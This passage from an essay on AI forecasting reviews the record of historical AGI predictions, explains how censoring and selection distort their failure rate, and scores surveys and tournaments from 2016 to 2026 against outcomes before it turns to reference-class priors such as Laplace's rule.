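The roboticist Hans Moravec used a more explicit method. In 1988, he extended the trend in computing power to the point where machines would match an estimate of the brain's, and *Timeline of AI timelines* lists his prediction as 2010. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, object that such arguments treat AI as a matter of "grind", meaning hard work and resources, and seldom show that no new insight is needed. Computing power kept growing up to 2010, but nobody knew by then how to turn it into general intelligence.

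### The sceptics

The mathematician Richard Bellman soon challenged the optimism of the 1957 speech, and he was right about its ten-year deadlines. He offered a mocking rule for anyone who wants honour as a prophet: "Never make negative predictions" (Bellman, *On “Heuristic Problem Solving,” by Simon and Newell*, 1958). Simon and Newell, in their *Reply* (1958), summed up his view of their predictions as "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist".

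The best-known sceptic was the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who wrote *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* for RAND in 1965. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, tested its claims against what happened. Several held up:

- The optimism of 1965 would fade, because AI research kept going through a cycle of early success, grand claims and unexpected difficulty.
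- Ambiguity in language would be a serious obstacle for the programs of the time.
- People recognise objects largely through unconscious processes and rely heavily on context, which those programs did not capture.

Dreyfus went wrong by taking these points too far. He suggested in the report that computers might be near their limits, and said that nobody could do anything "directly towards building machines which can be intelligent". He thought researchers would eventually have to turn to non-digital machines. By 2014, as Armstrong and colleagues point out, digital computers could already beat everyone at chess, translate most passages understandably and win the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Muehlhauser is more forgiving, because Dreyfus often wrote "digital computer" when the context shows he meant a computer programmed with the hand-written symbolic rules of the day. Dreyfus was right on that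 narrower reading, and largely for the right reasons. But a reader in 1965 who took his conclusion literally would have ruled out the systems of the 2020s, which run on digital computers.

Claims that AI was impossible in principle did worse. The librarian Mortimer Taube argued in 1961 that translation needs intuition and that computers cannot have it. The philosopher J. R. Lucas based his argument that year on Gödel's theorem, which states that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains statements it can neither prove nor disprove. Armstrong and colleagues note that Lucas's argument set no limit on what a machine could do, so it was of no use to forecasters and no achievement could refute it.

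The people who look best in hindsight doubted the optimists without naming a limit on what machines could do. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, suggested in 1961 that pattern recognition and translation might need a different type of computer, in which no single component has a simple, describable job. That describes modern neural networks fairly well, although they run on conventional digital hardware. In 1963 Shannon expected machines smarter than people to be "a long way in the future", if they came at all. At the 1961 discussion, John Pierce of Bell Labs, who professed no expertise in computers, asked "how long do we have to wait?" after Minsky bet on what a computer of the time might eventually do.

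It would have been hard to know in advance whom to believe. In 1955 McCarthy, Minsky, Shannon and the IBM engineer Nathaniel Rochester proposed a summer of AI research at Dartmouth College. They thought that ten people could make "a significant advance" in two months on at least one of a list of problems that included language, forming concepts and self-improvement. They promised less than the proposal's reputation suggests, but they still greatly underestimated the problems. Armstrong and colleagues think that theirs would still have seemed the most reliable estimate available. The organisers had built computers and programming languages, and computers were already doing mathematics that only highly skilled people could do, so nobody had much reason to expect ordinary English to be harder. Dreyfus, by contrast, had no background in AI. Muehlhauser guesses that with less than 15 hours of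 study at the time he might well have believed the optimists, and that with more than 40 he would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce. No one can test that guess, and he made it knowing what happened later.

### One wave of over-optimism about AGI

In Muehlhauser's reading of the history, hype about AGI peaked between 1956 and 1973. Most researchers then learned how hard the problem was, and few of them discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. This history supports only part of the common argument that AI researchers have repeatedly promised human-level machines and repeatedly failed, so their latest promises deserve the same skepticism.

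The second boom, in the early 1980s, was mainly about expert systems, programs that encoded specialists' rules for narrow tasks such as configuring computer orders. The forecasts Muehlhauser examined include only three individual predictions of human-level AI from 1971 to 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz, all based on trends in computing power. AI researchers introduced the term "AI winter" at a panel in 1984, during the boom, to warn against expecting too much. If Muehlhauser is right, the record has one clear episode of over-optimism about AGI, which is weak evidence for a general rule about how such episodes end.

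Even during that first wave, the famous names were more optimistic than their colleagues. In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie polled British and American computer scientists working in or near the field on when computers would reach adult human intelligence. *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions* gives the answers:

| Time until adult-level AI | Respondents |
|---|---|
| 5 years | 0 |
| 10 years | 1 |
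| 20 years | 16 |
| 50 years | 20 |
| More than 50 years | 26 |

Only 17 of the 63 respondents to Michie's 1972 survey expected AGI by 1992, and the median answer was 50 years, or 2022. The median is rough because Michie offered no option between 20 and 50 years. Its accuracy also depends on when AGI arrives, which nobody knows yet. It would be off by five years if AGI arrives in 2027 and by 28 years if AGI arrives in 2050.

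### Counting the predictions

Armstrong and Sotala tried to study more than the famous predictions. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Singularity Institute, a group concerned with the future of AI, searched the literature from 1950 onwards and collected 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong then reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster had given a range, or the year given a 50% chance if there was one. He did not adjust the dates of predictions about AI somewhat below or above human level.

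The predicted dates were widely scattered, and gaps of fifty years between them were common. Excluding the seven that fell after 2100, the 2014 paper gives a standard deviation of 26 years. The most common forecast, made in 34 of the 95 predictions, was that AI would arrive in 16 to 25 years. This fits the old joke that AI is always twenty years away, which is close enough to make the work seem relevant but too far off for anyone to check during the forecaster's career. The predictions did not fit the popular "Maes–Garreau law", which holds that people predict AI just in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of those gave a date within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

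Their most quoted finding was that experts did no better than non-experts. Of the 62 expert predictions, 21 (34%) put AGI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 (39%) of the 33 non-expert predictions. The two distributions looked almost identical.

This comparison was a mistake. Grace (2016) noticed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the public data had no column recording who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column recording how the forecaster reached the prediction, which had "expert authority" as one option. Exactly 62 entries had that label. An expert who gave a model or an argument was therefore counted as a non-expert, while a journalist who relied on experts could be counted as an expert. Moravec, Good and the inventor Ray Kurzweil each appeared in both groups. The 2014 paper repeats the faulty comparison, so neither paper should be cited for it.

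Sotala (2016), in a post also titled *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction but argued that there are still other grounds for distrusting expert timelines: experts disagree widely, many past predictions have proved false, and psychologists find that expertise develops poorly on tasks like this one. The last ground is the most useful because it gives a reason for the failures. People learn to judge well when they face similar cases repeatedly and soon find out whether they were right, but a forecaster of AGI faces a single case and may not live to see the result.

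AI Impacts re-examined the data and describes its changes in *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*. It removed duplicates, survey results entered as if they were one person's view, repeat predictions by the same person within ten years, and entries that were not about general AI. It also added some that the search had missed. Only 65 predictions remained. AI Impacts then sorted the forecasters by what they worked on, and Armstrong supplied new figures for how far ahead each group predicted. The median dates in this table are for predictions made since 2000:

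| Group | Predictions since 2000 | Median date | Share predicting AI 10–25 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 | 54% |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 | 27% |
| Futurists | 6 | about 2030 | 47% |
| Others | 6 | 2101 | 13% |

The groups' predictions differ, although the smaller groups are too small to support firm conclusions. Specialists in AGI gave dates 18 years earlier than other AI researchers. The specialists may have known something the others did not, or people who already thought AGI was near may have been more likely to choose the subject. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* favours the second explanation but cannot rule out the first.

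The cluster around twenty years may not be a sign of bias either. Suppose a forecaster believes that AGI has a 3% chance of arriving in any given year. The chance of its having arrived passes 50% after about 23 years, and if it doesn't arrive this year, the forecaster will give the same answer next year. Someone who says "about twenty years" for decades may therefore be consistent. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* makes the general point that some reasonable probability distributions look the same after time has passed. Predictions made before and after 2000 did put AGI a similar number of years away. But all six from before 1980 were shorter than the median of 30 years, which would happen by chance less than 2% of the time.

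### Why the failures do not give a base rate

The base rate of failure drawn from this record depends on which predictions are counted. Of the 95 dated predictions in Armstrong and Sotala's data, 15 had reached their dates by 2012, and all 15 had failed, a failure rate of 100%. Dividing those 15 by all 95 gives 16%, but that treats the 80 predictions still open as successes. The share of the 95 that eventually fail could be anywhere from 16% to 100%.

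Statisticians call this problem censoring, which occurs when observation ends before all the outcomes are known. It is unusually severe here because every prediction concerns the same event. Until AGI arrives, every predicted date that passes is a miss, however good the forecaster, and predictions that are too late go undetected. If AGI arrives in 2030, a prediction of 2090 will have been 60 years too late, but until then only predictions of earlier dates will have been shown to be wrong.

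Here is an invented case. In 1960, ten forecasters each name the year by which they think AGI has a 50% chance of having arrived. The first says 1970, the second 1980, and so on up to 2060. AGI then arrives in 2015. A historian who checked their record at different times would find this:

| Record checked at the end of | Forecasts settled | Came true | Apparent failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 2 | 0 | 100% |
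| 2000 | 4 | 0 | 100% |
| 2010 | 5 | 0 | 100% |
| 2015 | 10 | 5 | 50% |

Five of the ten 50% forecasts came true, so as a group the forecasters were perfectly calibrated. But for 55 years, none of the forecasts had come true. The final result was partly luck, because a single event settles all ten forecasts. If AGI had arrived in 2035, seven of the ten would have failed.

Censoring also undermines an argument in the 2012 paper. Armstrong and Sotala found that the failed predictions had about the same time horizons as the rest, and inferred that recent predictions probably had the same faults. AI Impacts replies that failed predictions are not a fair sample of old ones, because short predictions fail first. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000 one person predicts AGI in ten years, another in twenty and a third in thirty. By 2011 six of the nine predictions have failed, and half of those six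 are ten-year predictions, which made up only a third of the total. A resemblance between the failed predictions and the full set is therefore not a sign of a shared fault.

Selection adds to the difficulty, because bold predictions are more likely to be published, noticed and remembered, and so to be counted. A reader's comment, *Isn’t this article highly susceptible to hindsight bias?*, points out that if a group of experts had made very cautious claims in the 1960s, few people today would have heard of them. The reply concedes this but says that polls, where the problem is smaller, also show overconfidence. The way researchers record predictions can also favor bold ones. Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* reports that the original dataset included Kurzweil's side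 of the bet as a prediction but not Kapor's.

AI Impacts puts the effect of such publication biases at less than a decade, because surveys are less prone to them and give median dates only somewhat later than public statements do. It thinks the selection of optimists into the field has a larger effect, perhaps about two decades. Both figures are rough, and they measure differences between groups of forecasters, not distance from the true date. The sample is also narrow. Muehlhauser found that 46 of the 65 predictions came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and a single series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) cites an AI Impacts count of around 1,300 public predictions by 2018, including those in surveys, so the studies cover only a small share of the predictions people had made.

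One way to avoid censoring is to score predictions that all come due together. Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* made many about the technology of 2009. Armstrong and colleagues split them into 172 statements and had nine volunteers judge them in random order, counting anything that had come true by 2011. Of 531 judgements, 43% were "true" or "weakly true", 46% were "false" or "weakly false", and the rest were unclassifiable. Armstrong and colleagues considered this impressive for such specific claims ten years ahead. But in his own reviews, Kurzweil counted 102 out of 108 and 127 out of 147 predictions as successes, which suggests he was better at extending trends than at learning from the results. These predictions also concerned computing and its uses, not AGI. Forecasts of AI milestones made since 2016 give a fairer test, because many have now come due.

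### What the missed dates do show

We can still learn from missed dates when the forecasts come with probabilities. Suppose that in 1960 an optimist gives AGI a 90% chance of arriving by 2000, a sceptic gives it 20%, and an observer trusts them equally. AGI has not arrived by the end of 2000. The optimist had given that outcome a 10% chance and the sceptic 80%, so the observer should now favour the sceptic by eight to one. The same reasoning counts heavily against Simon's unqualified twenty-year prediction and only mildly against Good's "more probable than not". This is a good reason to distrust anyone who names a date for AGI with great confidence.

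The record also gives a reason not to defer to people just because they are experts, though a weaker one than the 2012 paper claimed. The Dartmouth organisers had the best credentials in the field and still greatly underestimated the problem, while Dreyfus, an outsider, saw many of the difficulties. Experts have since predicted dates that are decades apart, so most of them must be wrong by a wide margin. The combined spread of their answers may still be informative, as AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) argues. An expert's model or argument can also be very useful, since other people can check it. Studies of long-range forecasting in other fields give more direct evidence about experts' judgement.

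None of this shows that AGI is far off. The sceptic in the example gave AGI a 20% chance by 2000 and a 90% chance by 2035. A second sceptic might agree about 2000 but give it only a 25% chance by 2100. The failures of the twentieth century support both forecasts equally, so they cannot help anyone choose between them. Choosing either one requires evidence about the technology itself or about how comparable projects have gone.

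## How forecasts made since 2016 have scored

Nobody can fully score an AGI forecast until AGI arrives. But since 2016 researchers have also collected forecasts of smaller events, such as benchmark scores, company revenues and AI writing a good school essay, and many of these can now be scored. In the surveys and panels run since 2022, most forecasters expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, and their largest errors were on mathematics.

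### Scoring a set of forecasts

It is fairer to compare a forecaster's Brier score with the scores of other people, or of a simple rule, on the same questions than with the usual benchmark of 0.25. Answering 50% every time scores 0.25, which is too easy to beat when most of the events are unlikely. If one of ten events happens, a forecaster who gave each of them a 10% chance scores 0.09 without having had any idea which it would be.

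Forecasters answer many numerical questions about AI with a range. Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside these ranges. A forecaster's 80% intervals run from the 10th percentile to the 90th, so they should contain about eight outcomes in ten. If they contain only five, the forecaster was probably overconfident.

Coverage does not show whether forecasts were too high or too low. Suppose two forecasters each have six of ten outcomes inside their 80% intervals. The first has two outcomes above the range and two below, so the ranges were too narrow. The second has all four above, so that forecaster's estimates were also too low. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, measured direction by finding where each outcome fell on the forecasters' own distribution. If they gave a benchmark score a 90% chance of ending below 60% and it ended at 60%, the outcome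 was at their 90th percentile. Over many questions, an unbiased forecaster's percentiles spread evenly between 0 and 100, and a cluster near the top means progress was faster than expected.

### The researchers of 2016 and 2022

In 2016 Katja Grace's team surveyed 352 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. The resulting paper, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), gave reasons for and against trusting their forecasts. A long-term study had found political experts less accurate than crude extrapolation. But long-term progress in fields such as computer hardware and solar energy had been regular, and combining many people's forecasts usually improves them. The researchers had also forecast when AI would reach 32 specific milestones. They expected many of these within a decade, so those forecasts could be checked by then.

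Levermore (2023) scored those milestones six and a half years after the survey. He judged that ten had happened, while the researchers' probabilities implied about nine. Their Brier score was 0.21. He then worked out what they would have scored if all their dates had been further away or closer:

| Dates used | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times further away | 0.26 or 0.27 |
| 1.2 times further away | 0.25 |
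| As the researchers gave them | 0.21 |
| 1.2 times closer | 0.24 |
| 1.5 times closer | 0.29 |

The researchers therefore had the overall pace about right, but they were less good at telling which milestones would come first. Giving all 32 milestones the same 28% chance (nine in 32) would have scored 0.22, almost as good as the researchers' score. Levermore did find some skill at telling the milestones apart, because the score worsened to 0.31 when he shuffled the forecasts randomly among them. But he shuffled them only once, and the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27 with his way of rounding the probabilities. AI had moved faster than the researchers expected in writing and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics.

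Alexander graded the same forecasts in *Through a Glass Darkly* and also found them balanced, with six too early and six too late. Only one milestone fell outside the range between the researchers' 10% and 90% dates. They had been 90% sure that AI would by then beat the best humans at the video game *Angry Birds*, but it had not. Alexander calls that range a 90% interval, but it is an 80% interval, so it would have been normal for two or three of the twelve to fall outside it.

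Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with the same wording and about 740 researchers, only 45 of whom had taken part before. This time Alexander counted nine milestones that came earlier than the median forecast and none that came later. The researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening so early.

AI had already reached some of these milestones. An AI called Pluribus beat a World Series of Poker champion in 2019, but the researchers' median date for poker at that level was 2027. AI could write simple sorting programs in Python by 2021, but they forecast 2025. They may have assumed that nobody would ask about something already done, but that would not explain their forecasts for five other milestones. Their median forecasts for those ranged from four to ten years, and ChatGPT reached all five three months after the survey.

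Alexander suspects that people choose a number of years to match how hard a task sounds: about three for an easy task, five to ten for a medium one and fifty for a hard one. In 2016 these numbers happened to fit what came next, but by 2022 they no longer did. The two surveys partly support this idea. Forecast dates moved later by a median of three years between them. They would have moved six years if the researchers had always given the same number of years, and not at all if they had kept to fixed dates. Some of the 2016 survey's accuracy was therefore probably luck.

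### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) gave its forecasters more reason to think hard. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it for four months, until October 31, 2022, with 169 superforecasters and experts. Hadshar explains in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that participants worked in teams, revised their forecasts in four stages, and earned rewards both for accuracy and for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

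The institute has scored the 38 questions, out of 172, that have known answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
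| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On the olympiad question, the squared difference between forecast and outcome was 0.95 for the superforecasters and 0.84 for the experts, where 1 is the worst possible score. Both scores are very poor, although the experts gave the actual outcome nearly four times the probability that the superforecasters did.

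The same people were too optimistic about green technology, so they did not underestimate all technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median forecasts were 0.32 million for superforecasters and 0.60 million for experts.

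Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. But individuals failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen.

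More of the questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom has affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and AI experts 9%, but only five AI experts answered.

### The AI 2025 survey

Around the start of 2025, AI Digest asked people to forecast where AI would stand at the end of the year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes the 421 who answered. Most had worked on or studied AI, usually for five years or less. AI Digest found them mainly through its newsletter and social media, and half of them expected HLMI by 2030. These were their median forecasts:

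| Measure | At the time | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
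| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, except on Cybench. Many people answered after OpenAI had announced its o3 model, which had already raised the FrontierMath score to 24%, but reaching 40% still required a large gain.

The revenue forecast was too low by almost half, partly because the survey's starting figure relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI calculates that the right figure for December was about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew 4.8 times. Tripling $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion.

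The forecasters also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecast was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. These forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. This is mainly because the forecasters doubted that AI would give novices much help with weapons.

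### The LEAP panel

LEAP's forecasters were less bullish than AI Digest's, and they have missed by more. Several of their forecasts for the end of 2026 or even 2030 have already failed, because AI has passed the level they named:

| Measure | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Experts, summer 2025: 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard programming problems | Experts, late 2025: 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed |
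| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The FrontierMath forecast comes from *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, which also reports that members of the public expected only 50% by 2030. The programming forecast is from Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader commented there that the test had only 15 problems. The score of 33% meant solving five of them, and four earlier models had together solved three, so the jump looks larger than it was. The forecast was still far too low, since AI reached the level expected for 2030 almost at once.

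Forecasts of the time horizon did somewhat better. In April and May 2026, the panel forecast what the time horizon at 80% reliability would be at the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Before the survey closed, METR measured 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, more than double the 1.5 hours at the survey's start.

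Benjamin Todd, a writer who is on the panel, reviewed 18 months of forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and what they promised within six months tended to take six to 18. Even *AI 2027*, which many people thought extreme, forecast that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was in fact earning about $65 billion. But AI progress as a whole was only 70–90% as fast as in that scenario.

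Todd forecast a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel expected but about a third of the actual score. He gives two main reasons for his errors. AI had started to improve faster in 2024, and he didn't know whether that would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. When a score goes from 2% to 4%, it doubles, so the comparable step from 10% is to 20%, not 12%.

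### Mathematics

Forecasters did worst on mathematics. Epoch AI launched FrontierMath in December 2024, when AI could solve about 2% of its problems. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), by a mathematician who joined the project for its hardest tier, recalls a feeling at the launch that the test would be safe for years and that scores would not pass 5%. Scores reached 10–25% within months. Also in December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an open problem comparable to the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000. According to Todd, their median answer was about 2054, some thirty years away. Less than two years later, in September 2026, an OpenAI model produced a solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis,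 which he had found with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

LEAP's experts gave earlier dates when they answered a similar question in August and September 2025. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), the median forecast of 277 experts was a 10% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2027, rising to 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. For 2030, a quarter of them said 50% or more and another quarter said 10% or less. The optimists often cited Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that the company was close to solving a Millennium problem.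 The pessimists argued that such problems need new concepts that current AI could not supply, and pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven in 25 years.

The 10% forecast for 2027 may still get an excellent score. LEAP's question resolves "yes" only when the Clay Institute recognises the solution, which it cannot do under its rules until at least two years after publication. Even the Navier–Stokes solution of September 2026 cannot qualify before September 2028, so the 2027 question will almost certainly resolve "no", giving the experts' 10% a squared gap of 0.01. Dan Mayland gave 2% for 2027 because of this rule, but 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040, as he explains in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. Recognition took seven years for the only Millennium problem solved before 2026, and a similar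 delay would take both of the new solutions past 2030.

Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) had a median of December 2035 from 17 forecasters. Its resolution criteria are different, requiring the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the result. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until Claude pulled ahead near the end, so the Riemann proof might not count even after publication. A forecaster could lose points on either question despite correctly predicting what AI would be able to do.

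### Why other records show too much optimism

Collections of public predictions show the opposite error. Jessica Taylor, who posts as jessicata, gathers and grades such predictions every year. Of eleven predictions about 2025, eight overestimated AI progress, one was right, one was partly right, and one, Taylor's own, underestimated it. One person gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium problem in 2025. Another thought that within six months the AI agent Manus would be good enough to replace half of all white-collar jobs.

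Taylor warns that people who make notable predictions about the near future are more likely than others to expect impressive AI. The surveys and LEAP recruited people for their expertise or past accuracy and asked them all the same questions, so they include many who would never have announced a prediction. Neither collecting notable predictions nor recruiting people in this way gives a representative sample of what everyone thought.

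Most forecasters also expected little effect on GDP and employment by now, and Todd finds that they were right. They deserve some credit, because plenty of people were predicting mass unemployment. But the forecast was fairly easy to get right, since anyone who assumed nothing would change would have been right too.

The choice of questions affects forecasting scores as much as the choice of forecasters. Prieto scored forecasts on 69 questions from a Metaculus tournament that Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019, and found no bias overall. But the forecasters had expected too little progress on benchmarks and too much growth in computing power and in the number of AI papers. They would have looked biased if the tournament had asked only about benchmarks or only about paper counts. Prieto also doubts that we can learn much about AI from some of these measures. For example, one tracked the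 world's top supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations.

People who write forecasting questions about benchmarks also tend to choose tests that AI is failing, since there is little to forecast about a test it has already passed. Scores on these tests start near the bottom, so they can rise much further than they can fall.

Reviewing forecasts before their end date can also bias the results. The highest score on a fixed test can only go up, so a forecast for the end of 2026 can prove too low in April but cannot prove too high until the year is over. When Todd's review came out in October, he could already count the forecasts that were too low. His own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies, which he suspects is too high, was still open. Old AGI predictions have the opposite problem, where only the early dates could fail. Early review does not explain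 the error in LEAP's FrontierMath forecast, because AI passed the level expected for 2030 about four years early.

### How much the misses count for

Twenty misses in the same direction look like overwhelming evidence of bias. Whether they are depends on how far they share a cause.

Suppose a forecaster gives a median for each of twenty AI measures, and all twenty outcomes come in higher. If the forecaster has no bias, each outcome had a 50% chance of coming in high. If the forecaster tends to forecast too low, each had a larger chance, say 80%. Assuming the outcomes are independent, the chance of twenty highs is 0.5²⁰ (about one in a million) without bias and 0.8²⁰ (about 1.2%) with it, so the result is about 12,000 times as likely if the forecaster is biased.

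If a single cause, such as the general pace of AI progress, drives all twenty, they will all come in high or all come in low. The chance of twenty highs is then 50% without bias and 80% with it, so twenty highs favour bias by only 1.6 to 1, the same as a single miss would.

Real outcomes usually fall somewhere in between. A standard formula estimates how many independent results a set of *n* related ones is worth:

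*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *ρ* is the average correlation between pairs of errors. If *ρ* is 0.5, twenty results are equivalent to about 1.9 independent ones, and a thousand to just under two, so adding more benchmarks helps very little.

The recent misses seem to share a cause. Epoch AI finds that scores on the AI 2025 benchmarks tend to rise together, perhaps because they reflect one underlying capability. Todd's main explanation for his slow forecasts is that the faster trend continued. Anyone who expected it to fade would have been too low on mathematics, programming and time horizons at once. The sensible response is to make one substantial correction to the assumed pace. The misses don't show that forecasters will always be too slow. If progress slows in 2027, people who have made that correction could be too high on twenty questions at once.

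Accurate benchmark forecasts may also be weak evidence of skill at forecasting AGI. Suppose two people both forecast a score of 40% on FrontierMath for the end of 2025. One expects AGI in 2030 because benchmark problems seem close to real work, and the other expects it in 2055 because they seem far from it. The actual score of 40.7% matches both forecasts equally well, so it gives no reason to prefer either date.

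In the AI 2025 survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 scored about the same as people who expected it later. This is a good reason not to conclude that AI is on track for HLMI by 2030 just because the forecasters' median for HLMI was 2030 and their benchmark forecasts were about right. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* suggests that one might "naively" infer this. Similarly, in the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on the 38 resolved questions had almost no correlation with how likely they thought a catastrophe was by 2100.

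Epoch AI explains why a system could beat human experts on the RE-Bench benchmark and still be unable to do their work. The benchmark's tasks are tidy and give quick feedback, while real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many jobs running at once.

Mathematics is an important counterexample. Several of LEAP's pessimists thought that success on problems with known answers was a poor guide to success on unsolved ones, and Todd also expected a gap between the two. AI progressed from the first kind to the second within about a year. But mathematics offers clearer feedback than most jobs do, because a computer can check a proof. An AI system can therefore try many ideas and find out which ones work.

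Revenue is harder to dismiss, because customers seldom keep paying for something they find useless. Forecasters in both AI 2025 and LEAP underestimated it, which suggests that AI has become useful in ordinary work faster than they expected. But AI companies can earn a great deal by helping people do their jobs long before AI can do those jobs alone.

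## Building an estimate from reference classes and trends

One way to turn evidence like this into a date is to ask how often and how quickly people have succeeded at comparable projects. Another is to extend a measured trend until it reaches a level that seems high enough for AGI. In 2026, the reference-class method gave a chance of a few percent that AGI would arrive within ten years, while the best-known group of trend forecasters expected AI to replace human AI researchers in 2027.

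### Counting the years without success

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth summer project. Each year this person learns only how much effort went into AI and whether anyone has built AGI, which Davidson defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He then worked out what chance this person should give AGI in later years.

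The method treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. The forecaster starts as if they had already seen 1 + *b* imaginary trials, with one success and *b* failures, so the chance that the first real trial succeeds is 1/(1 + *b*). Each real failure adds one to the denominator, so after *n* failures the chance for the next trial is 1/(1 + *b* + *n*).

For a longer period, the forecaster multiplies the chances of failing in each year:

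(*b* + *n*)/(*b* + *n* + 1) × (*b* + *n* + 1)/(*b* + *n* + 2) × … × (*b* + *n* + *m* − 1)/(*b* + *n* + *m*)

Almost everything cancels, leaving (*b* + *n*)/(*b* + *n* + *m*) as the chance of *m* more failures in a row. The chance of at least one success in the next *m* trials is what remains:

*m* / (*b* + *n* + *m*)

From 1956 through the end of 2025, 70 years passed without AGI. The simplest choice, *b* = 1, gives the rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed for estimating whether the sun will rise tomorrow. It puts the probability of AGI arriving in the ten years from the start of 2026 at 10/(1 + 70 + 10), or about 12%. But Laplace's rule also implies that AGI had a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research and a 91% chance in the first ten, which is bolder than anything Herbert Simon predicted. Counting in months instead of years raises the 91% to 99%, even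 though the evidence is the same.

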